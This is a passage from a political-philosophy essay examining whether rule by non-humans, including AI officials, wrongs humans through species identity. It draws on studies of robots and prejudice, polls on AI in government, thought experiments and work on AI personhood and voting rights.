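Hamer and colleagues surveyed 9,807 students in 45 countries. Identification with humanity differed fairly little between countries, although students in India, South Africa and Ghana consistently scored highest. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, it was stronger in cultures with strong loyalty to family and other close groups. It was also stronger in countries with a lower quality of life. They suggest that people who hope to emigrate may have a motive to think of themselves as belonging anywhere. The results don't support the idea that only people in rich, cosmopolitan societies think in terms of humanity, although students are not a cross-section of any country.

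Even modest differences in how far people identify with humanity pose a difficulty for a complaint that is supposed to rest simply on being human. A defender could reply that the complaint depends on how far people have reason to identify with humanity, not on how far they say they do. But then questionnaire scores can't support or refute the first premise.

### "At least they eat"

Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020), in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, suspected that thinking about robots makes the differences between humans look small. They write that Latinos and Asians may eat different foods, "but at least they eat". They tested the idea in six studies with more than 3,000 participants.

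Among 181 people, those who felt most anxious about robots tended to be the least prejudiced against immigrants and other human groups. In one of the experiments that followed, 323 people read a news article saying either that robots were taking over human jobs or that the robot workforce was a passing fad. Those who read that robots were taking over jobs named slightly fewer groups they would refuse to live near, an average of 0.38 out of four compared with 0.59. The difference only just reached statistical significance, and the experiment included no neutral article for comparison.

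In another experiment, researchers asked 599 people how they would feel about an immigrant, or someone of another race, religion or sexual orientation, in roles such as politician, military commander and son- or daughter-in-law. Half of the participants also rated "an advanced humanoid robot" for the same roles. That half rated the human groups almost eight points higher on a 100-point scale than the other half did. A sense of common humanity could explain this, but so could a contrast effect, since an immigrant commander may seem more acceptable when compared with a robot commander.

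The next experiment's results are harder to explain as a contrast between ratings, because participants divided up money. The researchers asked 729 people to imagine being treasurer of a future community and share out bonuses averaging $100. When all the workers were human, participants gave black workers $4.67 less than white workers. When some of the workers were robots, the gap fell to $1.29. The gap between Asian and white workers also shrank, but the change was not statistically significant.

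In the last two experiments, the researchers measured identification directly. They had 583 people write a short essay about the growing robot workforce, a time they had felt anxious, or their breakfast. Those who wrote about robots put about one more of twelve human groups in the same category as themselves than the others did, but overall they were no less prejudiced. Jackson and colleagues thought this might be due to chance or to the sorting task being absorbing, so they tried again with 607 people and a simpler measure. Some participants read that robots might soon be marrying people, taking jobs "and even running for office". Everyone then chose one of six pairs of circles, labelled "You" and "Humanity", that overlapped to different degrees. Those who had read about robots chose pairs about two-thirds of a step closer to complete overlap than the control group did, and they were also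 less prejudiced.

Across the six studies, the effect on prejudice was small, averaging about a quarter of a standard deviation. Repeating the result within one paper is also weaker evidence than replication by other laboratories. Jackson and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their own data from 37 nations, where prejudice had grown more in the countries that automated fastest, partly because unemployment had risen. They suggest that people may unite when they think of robots as a rival group, but may blame immigrants when they notice only that jobs are scarce.

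The most useful result for the species-identity complaint is that a few sentences about robots can make people feel closer to humanity. This fits the earlier suggestion that non-human rule might help create the identity it offends. But the researchers measured how warmly people felt towards other humans, not whether they thought it was wrong for robots to hold office. The residents could feel more solidarity and treat one another more kindly while remaining content with their officials.

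### If it takes a threat

*Why having robot co-workers might make you less prejudiced* (Jackson, Gray and Castelo, 2020) compares the effect to *Independence Day*, the film Williams used as an easy case, in which humanity unites against an alien attack. If people identify with humanity mainly when something threatens it, critics can say that the feeling is a form of alarm, which makes sense against invaders but has no purpose under officials who are kind and will stay kind. On this view, residents who still feel it are reacting to a threat that does not exist.

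A defender can reply that threats often show people what they already cared about. Villagers may go years without thinking about the local wood, then find that they care about it very much when a developer wants to cut it down. Few people would say that the developer's plans had created a false attachment.

The experiments give this reply some support, because some of them involved no obvious threat. In the bonus experiment, the robots lived and worked beside humans with roughly equal status, and the pay gap still shrank. Jackson and colleagues conclude that the presence of robots can be enough to have this effect, even without a sense of danger. So the residents might go on feeling human in this way under officials they had no reason to fear.

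The same experiments also give critics an argument. Jackson, Gray and Castelo think that people will always divide the world into "us" and "them" but are flexible about who belongs in each group. If reading a paragraph about robots can lead people to see a stranger of another race as one of "us", working beside non-human officials for forty years might lead them to see the officials that way too. People's identification with humanity would then count for less, just as the villagers' attachment to the wood would if they came to feel the same about the developer's car park a generation later.

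### Who would rather have the machine?

The survey evidence on non-human rule is about AI, and it shows that many people are willing to accept it. Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* reports a 2021 survey by IE University in which 51 per cent of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support was 31 per cent in Britain, 40 per cent in the United States and above 75 per cent in China. More recently, the Collective Intelligence Project, which runs a series of international surveys, asked 1,103 people in 69 countries a similar question, and 36.6 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives.

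People can agree with that statement without wanting to live under AI. A man may think his doctor would choose his meals better and still want to choose them himself. Some respondents may have been expressing their opinion of politicians. Lechterman notes that automated politicians don't get tired and are hard to bribe, and someone who has just read about a corruption scandal might favour any replacement with those qualities. Still, a respondent who thought only humans could properly govern humans would have a strong reason to reject the proposal to replace politicians, and about half of the Europeans accepted it.

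Other polls show more reluctance. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adults how much they trusted AI to make ethical decisions, 23 per cent said a great deal or a fair amount, and 64 per cent said not much or not at all. For unbiased decisions, the figures were 32 and 56 per cent. The consulting firm BCG (2026) found that nearly two-thirds of people wanted human oversight built into digital government services. We can't tell from these answers whether people doubt that AI is good at making decisions or think it has no right to make them.

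An experiment can separate the two more easily because researchers can hold the decision constant. In *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024), participants earned tokens worth real money through a coin toss, a counting task and a puzzle, and were then paired up. To decide how to redistribute each pair's tokens, they could choose either a human stranger with nothing to gain or an algorithm based on what several hundred other people had considered fair.

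Participants chose the algorithm about 64 per cent of the time. Chugunova and Luhan had expected people to use it to avoid a biased human, so in some sessions they told everyone which of two paintings the others preferred, which gave the human a possible reason to favour some participants over others. This made no difference to how often participants chose the algorithm. But they later rated human decisions as slightly more satisfying, even after the researchers accounted for what each decision gave them. Decisions that followed no consistent principle of fairness annoyed them most, whether a human or the algorithm had made them.

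This slight preference for human decisions is the closest thing in these studies to people disliking a decider because it isn't human, but it appeared among people who had mostly chosen the algorithm. Nearly all the participants were students, who earned less than nine euros on average. The algorithm had no goals and applied the views of several hundred people, so choosing it over one stranger might even count as favoring humanity.

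### What people mind

People seem to react more strongly to AI in government. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2020 experiment in Germany by Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich. Participants regarded decisions that AI made alone as illegitimate, but objected less when AI supported human officials. This could reflect a wish for human rulers, or for somebody who can correct mistakes and take the blame.

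In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) showed 1,198 people in Britain short descriptions of how the state handles taxes, welfare claims and the risk assessments used in bail decisions. Some read about human officials doing this work, and others read about AI doing it with clear benefits. The rest read about the same benefits along with a warning that the state would come to depend on the AI, that people might not be able to challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

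Reading only about the benefits of AI raised people's trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but it also made them feel less in control. Agreement with statements such as "we are losing control over the important decisions of government" rose from 4.14 to 4.50. Among people who also read one of the three warnings, agreement reached about 5.4, and roughly two-thirds wanted the state to use less AI. For them, the favourable description accounted for a little over a quarter of the total increase in perceived loss of control, and the warning for the rest.

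The warnings describe faults that Pettit's and Rost's theories already cover, and a human government can have all of them. A state might depend on a few irreplaceable civil servants who explain nothing and hear no appeals. The officials in the country with non-human rulers give their reasons and regularly lose before a tribunal, so at least two of the warnings wouldn't apply to them. People given no warning also felt a loss of control, though a smaller one, and this is more promising for the complaint. Wuttke and colleagues suggest that people may find AI impersonal and alien however well it works.

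That smaller effect has other possible explanations, though. The participants had presumably heard of opaque algorithms before the experiment, and would still have known about the problem when the description left it out. Only those who read about AI, rather than human officials, were reading about a change from the present arrangement, and change can be unsettling in itself. Distrust of AI may also be distrust of the human-run companies that make it.

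People also dislike uses of AI in politics that don't involve making decisions. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 people in Germany about using AI in public deliberation, for example to moderate discussions or check facts. Wuttke and colleagues report that the respondents reacted negatively. A moderator doesn't govern anybody in the sense that matters here, so this reaction can't be purely an objection to non-human rule.

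### From disliking to being wronged

Surveys could undermine the complaint by showing that hardly anyone identifies with humanity, or that people who do are no more opposed to non-human officials than anyone else. Either result would matter, because the complaint depends on an identity that people actually have. Research so far suggests that many people have this identity and that it affects how they treat one another, but the studies described here don't establish whether it makes them object to non-human rulers.

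Evidence of that kind still wouldn't show that non-human rule wrongs anyone. Before the First World War, many British women signed petitions against giving women the vote. The petitions were good evidence of what those women wanted, but they didn't show that an all-male electorate was treating women justly. We need a moral principle to infer what rulers owe people from what people dislike, and a larger sample wouldn't provide one.

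For Stilz and for Margalit and Raz, however, a group's claim depends partly on how many of its members share an attitude, so survey results are directly relevant. Existing polls are poor evidence that an overwhelming majority wants human government, since in many places a third or more of respondents are open to AI deciding for them. A poll about a hypothetical government also can't show how people would feel after living under it for twenty years. If Hechter is right about foreign rulers, many who object now would come to accept non-human officials who governed effectively and fairly.

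Researchers could test the complaint more directly by describing three equally able officials, one local, one human from abroad and one non-human, who all answer to the same tribunal. They could ask participants whether they like each arrangement and whether each official owes the residents an apology for holding office. If many people said that only the non-human owed an apology, the complaint would at least describe something they believe. If they said that the human from abroad owed one too, they would be objecting to outsiders.

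## Cases that separate the explanations

A survey could tell us only which rulers people object to. To judge whether they are right to object, it helps to find cases where the rival explanations of what is wrong with non-human rule give different answers. These explanations are domination, inferior standing, lost self-government and offended species identity. Williams's managers don't help us choose between them, because all four count against the managers. Nobody chose the managers or can remove them, they give orders to everyone else, and they treat human ways as a fault to correct.

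In the following cases, the rulers are kind, fair and about as capable as the people they govern, but they hold power in different ways.

- Human conquerors arrive from an island nobody had heard of. They take the country without bloodshed, and no one can remove them.
- Non-humans win office in elections that humans could have won instead. The voters are all human and can dismiss them.
- Non-humans who grew up in human families, with the same schools and citizenship as everyone else, stand for office and win.
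- The rulers' ancestors were ordinary people who altered their children's genes, and each generation went further. The altered can no longer have children with anybody else. Everyone may vote, but only the altered may hold office.
- Every adult in a country votes, after a long and honest debate, to hand the government to non-humans for good. Sixty years later the voters' grandchildren live under it and have no means of ending it.

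The table gives the answer to whether the residents have a complaint on each explanation.

| Case | Domination | Inferiority | Lost self-government | Offended species identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human conquerors | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Non-humans whom humans can vote out | No | No | No | Yes |
| Non-humans raised among humans and elected | No | No | No | Depends on what "human" means |
| Altered descendants of humans | Only if they act together | Yes | Partly | Depends on what "human" means |
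| Permanent non-human rule, for those who voted for it | Yes | Depends on how the rulers live | No | No |
| The same rule, for their grandchildren | Yes | Depends on how the rulers live | Yes | Yes, for those who mind |

### Losing to a non-human candidate

The elected non-humans are the best test of the species-identity explanation, because under the other explanations, no one has a complaint against them. Lechterman mentions two loose examples of such candidates, neither of which won. Alisa was a chatbot that challenged Vladimir Putin for the Russian presidency in 2018, and SAM's developers in New Zealand had similar intentions.

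Suppose a far more capable non-human wins an election, and a woman who voted for its human opponent is dismayed. She can fairly say that her neighbours chose badly. But to have a complaint against the winner, she would have to say that it had a duty to her not to stand. If it had withdrawn for her sake, the many humans who wanted it would have lost the government they preferred so that she could have the one she preferred. We don't expect human candidates to do that. An atheist who wins an election in a devout town may cause real distress, and he should take some care to be considerate during religious holidays, but he doesn't owe the residents an apology for winning.

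A defender can reply that the woman does have a complaint, but that the majority's choice outweighs it. This is consistent, since the complaint was only ever pro tanto. But it implies that every human who votes for a non-human helps to wrong the neighbours who didn't. That is hard to believe of a man who voted for the non-human only because he thought it had the better plan for the hospitals.

The defender could say instead, more plausibly, that the wrong disappears when humans freely choose their rulers. But then uninvited non-human officials wrong people because nobody chose them, and human conquerors wrong people in the same way. The defender still has to explain why it also matters that the officials are not human.

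### Conquerors in helmets

One way to look for this addition is to hide the rulers' species. Suppose the conquerors keep their helmets on for ten years, so the residents don't know what they are. Then one of them takes his helmet off and turns out to be human. On the species-identity view, residents who had taken the conquerors for aliens now have less to complain about, because part of their grievance rested on a mistake. Most of them would probably say that their complaint hasn't changed, because they are still conquered.

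They might still be relieved, and for a good reason. A resident who learns that her rulers are human can hope that her great-grandchildren will be indistinguishable from theirs. William the Conqueror's followers took most of the land in England, but about a century later a royal official, Richard FitzNigel, wrote that among free people it was hardly possible to tell the English from the Normans. Williams noticed that humans and aliens could never merge like that.

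So the rulers' species can affect how long a division lasts. Kolodny's theory allows for this, since he thinks a hierarchy matters less if it is brief. Some human castes have also kept themselves apart for many centuries by forbidding intermarriage, and the people beneath them had much the same reason to despair.

### The mayor of Lisbon

Suppose a couple in Lisbon adopted an alien as a baby. She is now the city's mayor, and half the people who voted for her remember her from school. Whether anyone in Lisbon has a complaint based on species identity depends on what "human" means. If it is a biological term, she isn't human, however long she has lived among humans. A voter who objected to her on this ground would sound much like one who objected to a mayor because her grandparents came from Angola.

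If "human" is the everyday concept that Grau defends, the mayor may well count as human, as Savulescu's silicon neighbours do, and nobody has a complaint. But then the objection is to rulers who haven't lived among us, which also covers the human conquerors from the unknown island. A defender of the objection has to choose between a complaint that seems unjust to the mayor and one that people could also make against human strangers.

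The altered rulers have the opposite combination, since they share our ancestors and our whole past but no longer belong to our species by the usual biological test. If the changes were gradual enough, no parent was ever of a different species from her own child. A distinctive wrong of non-human rule would then have emerged over generations without any change in how the rulers treated anyone. A defender can accept this, because people also go bald gradually, without the loss of any single hair making them bald.

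The residents' more obvious grievance is that their families can never hold office and the rulers' families always will. They would have this grievance even if only the rulers' eye colour had been altered. It is mainly a complaint about inferior standing. The voters can dismiss any individual ruler, so on Pettit's view the altered dominate them only if the altered are organized enough to act as a group. Ypi would add that the voters lack an equal chance of office, which is why the table lists their self-government as partly lost.

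### A vote nobody can take back

If you owe me something, I can release you from it, so when every adult votes for non-human rule, each gives up any complaint about the rulers' species. The vote is also an act of self-government, though it is their last.

The voters' consent doesn't remove domination. A man who signs himself over to a kind slave-owner is as much in his owner's power as a man born into slavery. Whether the voters have inferior standing depends on how the rulers live. Lechterman imagines an "algocrat", an AI that studies everything ever digitized and governs by its own judgment of the common good. He suggests that arguments from social equality may fail against it, because it would not live among us or expect social privileges. He finds more promise in the idea that people would reasonably feel alienated from policies that didn't come from their own agency. This explanation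 fits people who never chose an algocrat better than people who had all asked for one.

The vote also has to be genuine. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain who is conscious and as intelligent as an adult human. The company that makes her deceives her, erases her memories and rewrites her goals until she is safe and useful. Bradley and Saad doubt that her consent could make this acceptable. She can't consent in advance to the process that makes her willing to consent, and she can't give informed consent while the company is deceiving her. They add that we ask for stronger evidence of consent when a risky procedure mainly benefits someone else, such as donating a kidney to a stranger. For the same reasons, would-be rulers who manipulated voters before the ballot would not have their genuine consent. Bradley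 and Saad also note that someone who consents now may not consent later, after their mind has changed.

The voters' grandchildren never agreed. John Locke held that a father can't bind his children by an agreement. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson calculated from mortality tables that a generation lasts about nineteen years, and told James Madison that every constitution naturally expires after that. But almost everyone lives under a constitution they never voted on, and few people feel wronged by it, partly because they can usually amend it. The grandchildren's inability to change their government explains their complaint well enough, without any appeal to species. They would have the same complaint if their grandparents had handed the country permanently to a human royal family.

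Species identity gives a further complaint to those grandchildren who mind having non-human rulers. After sixty years of good government, they may be few. Whether the others' contentment counts depends partly on how they came to be content. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, assumes that how people acquired their desires affects whether they are truly self-governing. He uses Alfred Mele's story of Ann, an industrious graduate student, and Beth, a relaxed one whom the dean hypnotizes until she is just like Ann. Although the two now want the same things, the dean has damaged Beth's autonomy.

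Bales doesn't think every outside influence has this effect, since all our desires come from somewhere. A granddaughter who likes her rulers because a non-human judge once treated her kindly resembles Ann. If her school trained her to like them to keep them in power, she is closer to Beth. The same goes for children whom human governments bring up to love human governments.

### Where the discomfort comes from

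In the comparison between the two countries, only species identity gives people a complaint against one government that they don't have against the other. Some readers will agree with every argument so far and still feel that non-human government is wrong. That feeling might be evidence that the other explanations have missed something, or it might be a habit people acquired because non-human rulers, if there had been any, would have been dangerous.

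In *Speciesism and Tribalism*, Jaquet illustrates how a debunking argument works. Pam gets home after a night out and sees a kangaroo sitting at her kitchen table. Then she remembers eating mushrooms that make people hallucinate marsupials. There may still be a kangaroo in the kitchen, but seeing one no longer gives her a reason to think so.

Our ancestors had no non-human rulers, but those who dreaded being in the power of predators or hostile strangers were more likely to survive, and discomfort with non-human rulers might have come from that dread. Films in which friendly aliens turn out to want the planet may also have contributed. A dread with this history may be quite a good guide to danger, but it may well persist in the comparison between the two countries, where there is no danger. Charles Darwin once put his face close to the thick glass in front of a puff adder at the London zoo,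 determined not to flinch. When the snake struck, he jumped back a yard or two, even though he knew he was safe.

This is a guess about evolution, and other histories would also fit the feeling. Jaquet is arguing against the belief that humans matter more than other animals, which he traces to tribalism, our tendency to favour members of our own group. In an experiment by Michael Billig and Henri Tajfel, people were told they had been put into groups at random and were asked to share out money anonymously. They chose to give their own group less rather than give the other group more. A voter who would accept a somewhat worse human government to keep non-humans from ranking above humans may be doing something similar. Jaquet distrusts tribalism because it evolved for reasons unrelated to moral truth and because it has produced a vast number of false moral beliefs, including racist ones.

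A defender can reply that we could explain away loyalty to family and nation in the same way. Patriotism, for example, is plainly a way of favouring one's group. In *The Human Prejudice* Williams notes that his critics describe all these attachments as sympathy that shrinks with distance, whether spatial, familial, national, racial or between species. He answers that our inability to care equally about all suffering is "a condition of our existence and our sanity". If a suspicious origin discredits species loyalty, it seems to discredit a mother's special concern for her own son too.

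The reply works well against the argument from evolution, because moral truth played no more part in the evolution of parental loyalty than in that of tribal loyalty. It works less well against the argument from past errors, because these loyalties have different records. Family loyalty has caused many feuds and much nepotism, but it is also why most children are looked after. National loyalty has led to much more killing. Species loyalty has hardly been tested against non-human persons, unless we count the human-like species that once lived alongside ours, which Williams says disappeared "probably with our assistance".

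Family loyalty also has support that doesn't depend on anybody's feelings. Jaquet, in *A Debunking Argument Against Speciesism*, borrows the example of a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo. Someone who learns he took the pill should suspend judgment unless he has independent reasons for the belief. We have independent reasons to think parents should favor their own children, because a small child needs particular people who put her first. Pugh and colleagues offered a similar kind of reason for loyalty to humanity by appealing to what humans have achieved together. The discomfort adds very little to these reasons, whether they are good or bad.

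Even a fully successful defense of loyalty to humanity would justify only that loyalty, not the claim that government by non-humans wrongs us. Most of us are far more loyal to our families than to humanity, but we don't think a mayor from another family wrongs us by governing. Loyalty to a nation often comes with a claim to national self-government, but theories of self-government already explain that claim.

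### When humans are the rulers

In the reverse case, a few thousand aliens settle in the country with the human government. They obey its laws, and its tribunals treat them as well as they treat anyone else. If a difference in species gives humans a complaint against good non-human officials, it gives the settlers the same complaint against good human ones.

The country's cows don't have this complaint. Williams says in *The Human Prejudice* that no other species we live with can "articulate, reflect on, or be motivated by reasons appealing to their species membership". We can treat this ability as a condition for having the complaint. The settlers meet it if they feel about their kind as we do about ours. Williams adds that a white man is already prejudiced if he thinks the only question about women or people of colour is how "we" should treat "them". A human parliament would make the same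 mistake if it debated the settlers' future without asking them.

It is less clear whether AIs could have the complaint. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that an AI could be a person even if it felt nothing. They rely on John Rawls's view that a full member of society needs the capacities for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good, meaning an idea of what is worth pursuing in life. They don't think current AIs have these capacities or that future ones will develop them spontaneously, but they think people may soon be able to build AIs that have them. In their view, humans would then owe those AIs full political enfranchisement.

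Species identity is separate from having a sense of justice and a plan of life, since an AI could have both without caring that it was an AI. It is also hard to say what an AI's species would be. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that artificial persons might split into any number of duplicates, merge them again or restore an earlier version of themselves. An artificial person might identify with its copies, with AIs in general or with the humans whose writing it learned from. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suspect that an AI trained on so much human writing would understand our standpoint far better than we could understand its.

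Emma's case shows that someone can be excluded from politics without objecting to being governed by a different kind of being. Her makers based her on brain scans of thousands of volunteers, and she has the background knowledge and beliefs of an ordinary person, so she might well think of herself as human and have no objection to human officials. Yet she can't vote, own property or make contracts, and the company stops her from forming political opinions in case they annoy its customers. Bradley and Saad say this plausibly wrongs her, because rational agents have a significant interest in helping to shape the arrangements that affect them. A vote would do much to satisfy that interest, even if she always used it to elect humans.

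The same is true of the wider debate about who belongs in an electorate. Democratic theorists mostly say that people should have a vote because public decisions affect them or because they must obey the law. Neither test involves species. Both need a further condition, since nobody thinks a river should get a vote because a new dam affects it. Theorists may require that voters have conscious interests, or that they can understand a law and judge whether it is legitimate. An AI that met these conditions would have a claim to vote, but no claim to be governed by other AIs.

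But giving AIs the vote could lead to non-human rule. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask how many votes an AI should have if it can copy itself at will. If every copy had one, AIs might outnumber human voters within days and elect whoever they liked. A defender of species identity would have to say that the new government wronged the humans. If humans prevented this by refusing AIs the vote, they would wrong the AIs in the way Bradley and Saad describe. On the defender's own view, they would also wrong any AI that minded being ruled by humans.

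### Can defenders accept the reversal?

They can accept it without contradicting themselves. A Basque separatist doesn't weaken his case by granting that Bretons have a similar one, and Williams thought another species could have the same concept of loyalty and apply it to itself. But in a country with two species, every official belongs to one or the other, so somebody always has a complaint. Belgium has a similar problem with languages, and its constitution requires equal numbers of French-speaking and Dutch-speaking ministers, not counting the prime minister. A mixed cabinet might likewise leave humans and aliens with only a small grievance each.

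Howells-Whitaker and Lazar raise the possibility of humans and artificial persons living under separate constitutions and dealing with each other as two peoples. They leave open whether this would be better than a shared constitution, and whether a human could opt into the artificial persons' constitution. Defenders of species identity have a reason to favour separation, since each kind would have its own rulers. But humans and AIs would still depend on the same power stations, and a law that assigned neighbours to different governments based on their kind would remind many people of apartheid.

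Others would prefer to prevent the question from arising. According to Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, a dozen American states have considered bills since 2022 that would deny AIs legal personhood in advance. A range of organizations have also endorsed a declaration that nobody should design AIs that deserve personhood. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't think humans could escape their duties to an artificial person by passing a law, though they agree that we should ask whether to create such persons at all. If we never created them, defenders would avoid the problem with AIs but would still face the one with aliens.

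Developers might instead create AIs that love being governed by humans. Bales considers AIs that are willing servants, happy in their work, free to leave and with no earlier desires for their makers to overwrite. He argues that creating them would still impair their autonomy, because their makers would have chosen their desires to suit human interests. His argument is about servants and may not apply to citizens, since a citizen who likes her government may have many other desires of her own. But defenders of species identity would have trouble recommending this solution. If it were acceptable to design new minds not to mind human rule, it would presumably be acceptable for non-human rulers to design the next generation of humans not to mind theirs.

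Some defenders will want to say that humans have the complaint and AIs don't. They could appeal to the common view, which Williams mentions, that group loyalty is more acceptable in subordinate groups than in dominant ones, but that would favour the AIs as long as humans are in charge. They could instead say that human beings matter to human beings, so an AI's loyalty to its own kind gives a human official no reason to step aside. Williams's account seems to allow a human to say this, but it equally allows an alien official to tell us that our loyalty is a reason for us and not for him. For the species-identity complaint to hold, the alien official must be wrong, and then the human official is wrong too, because both use the same argument.
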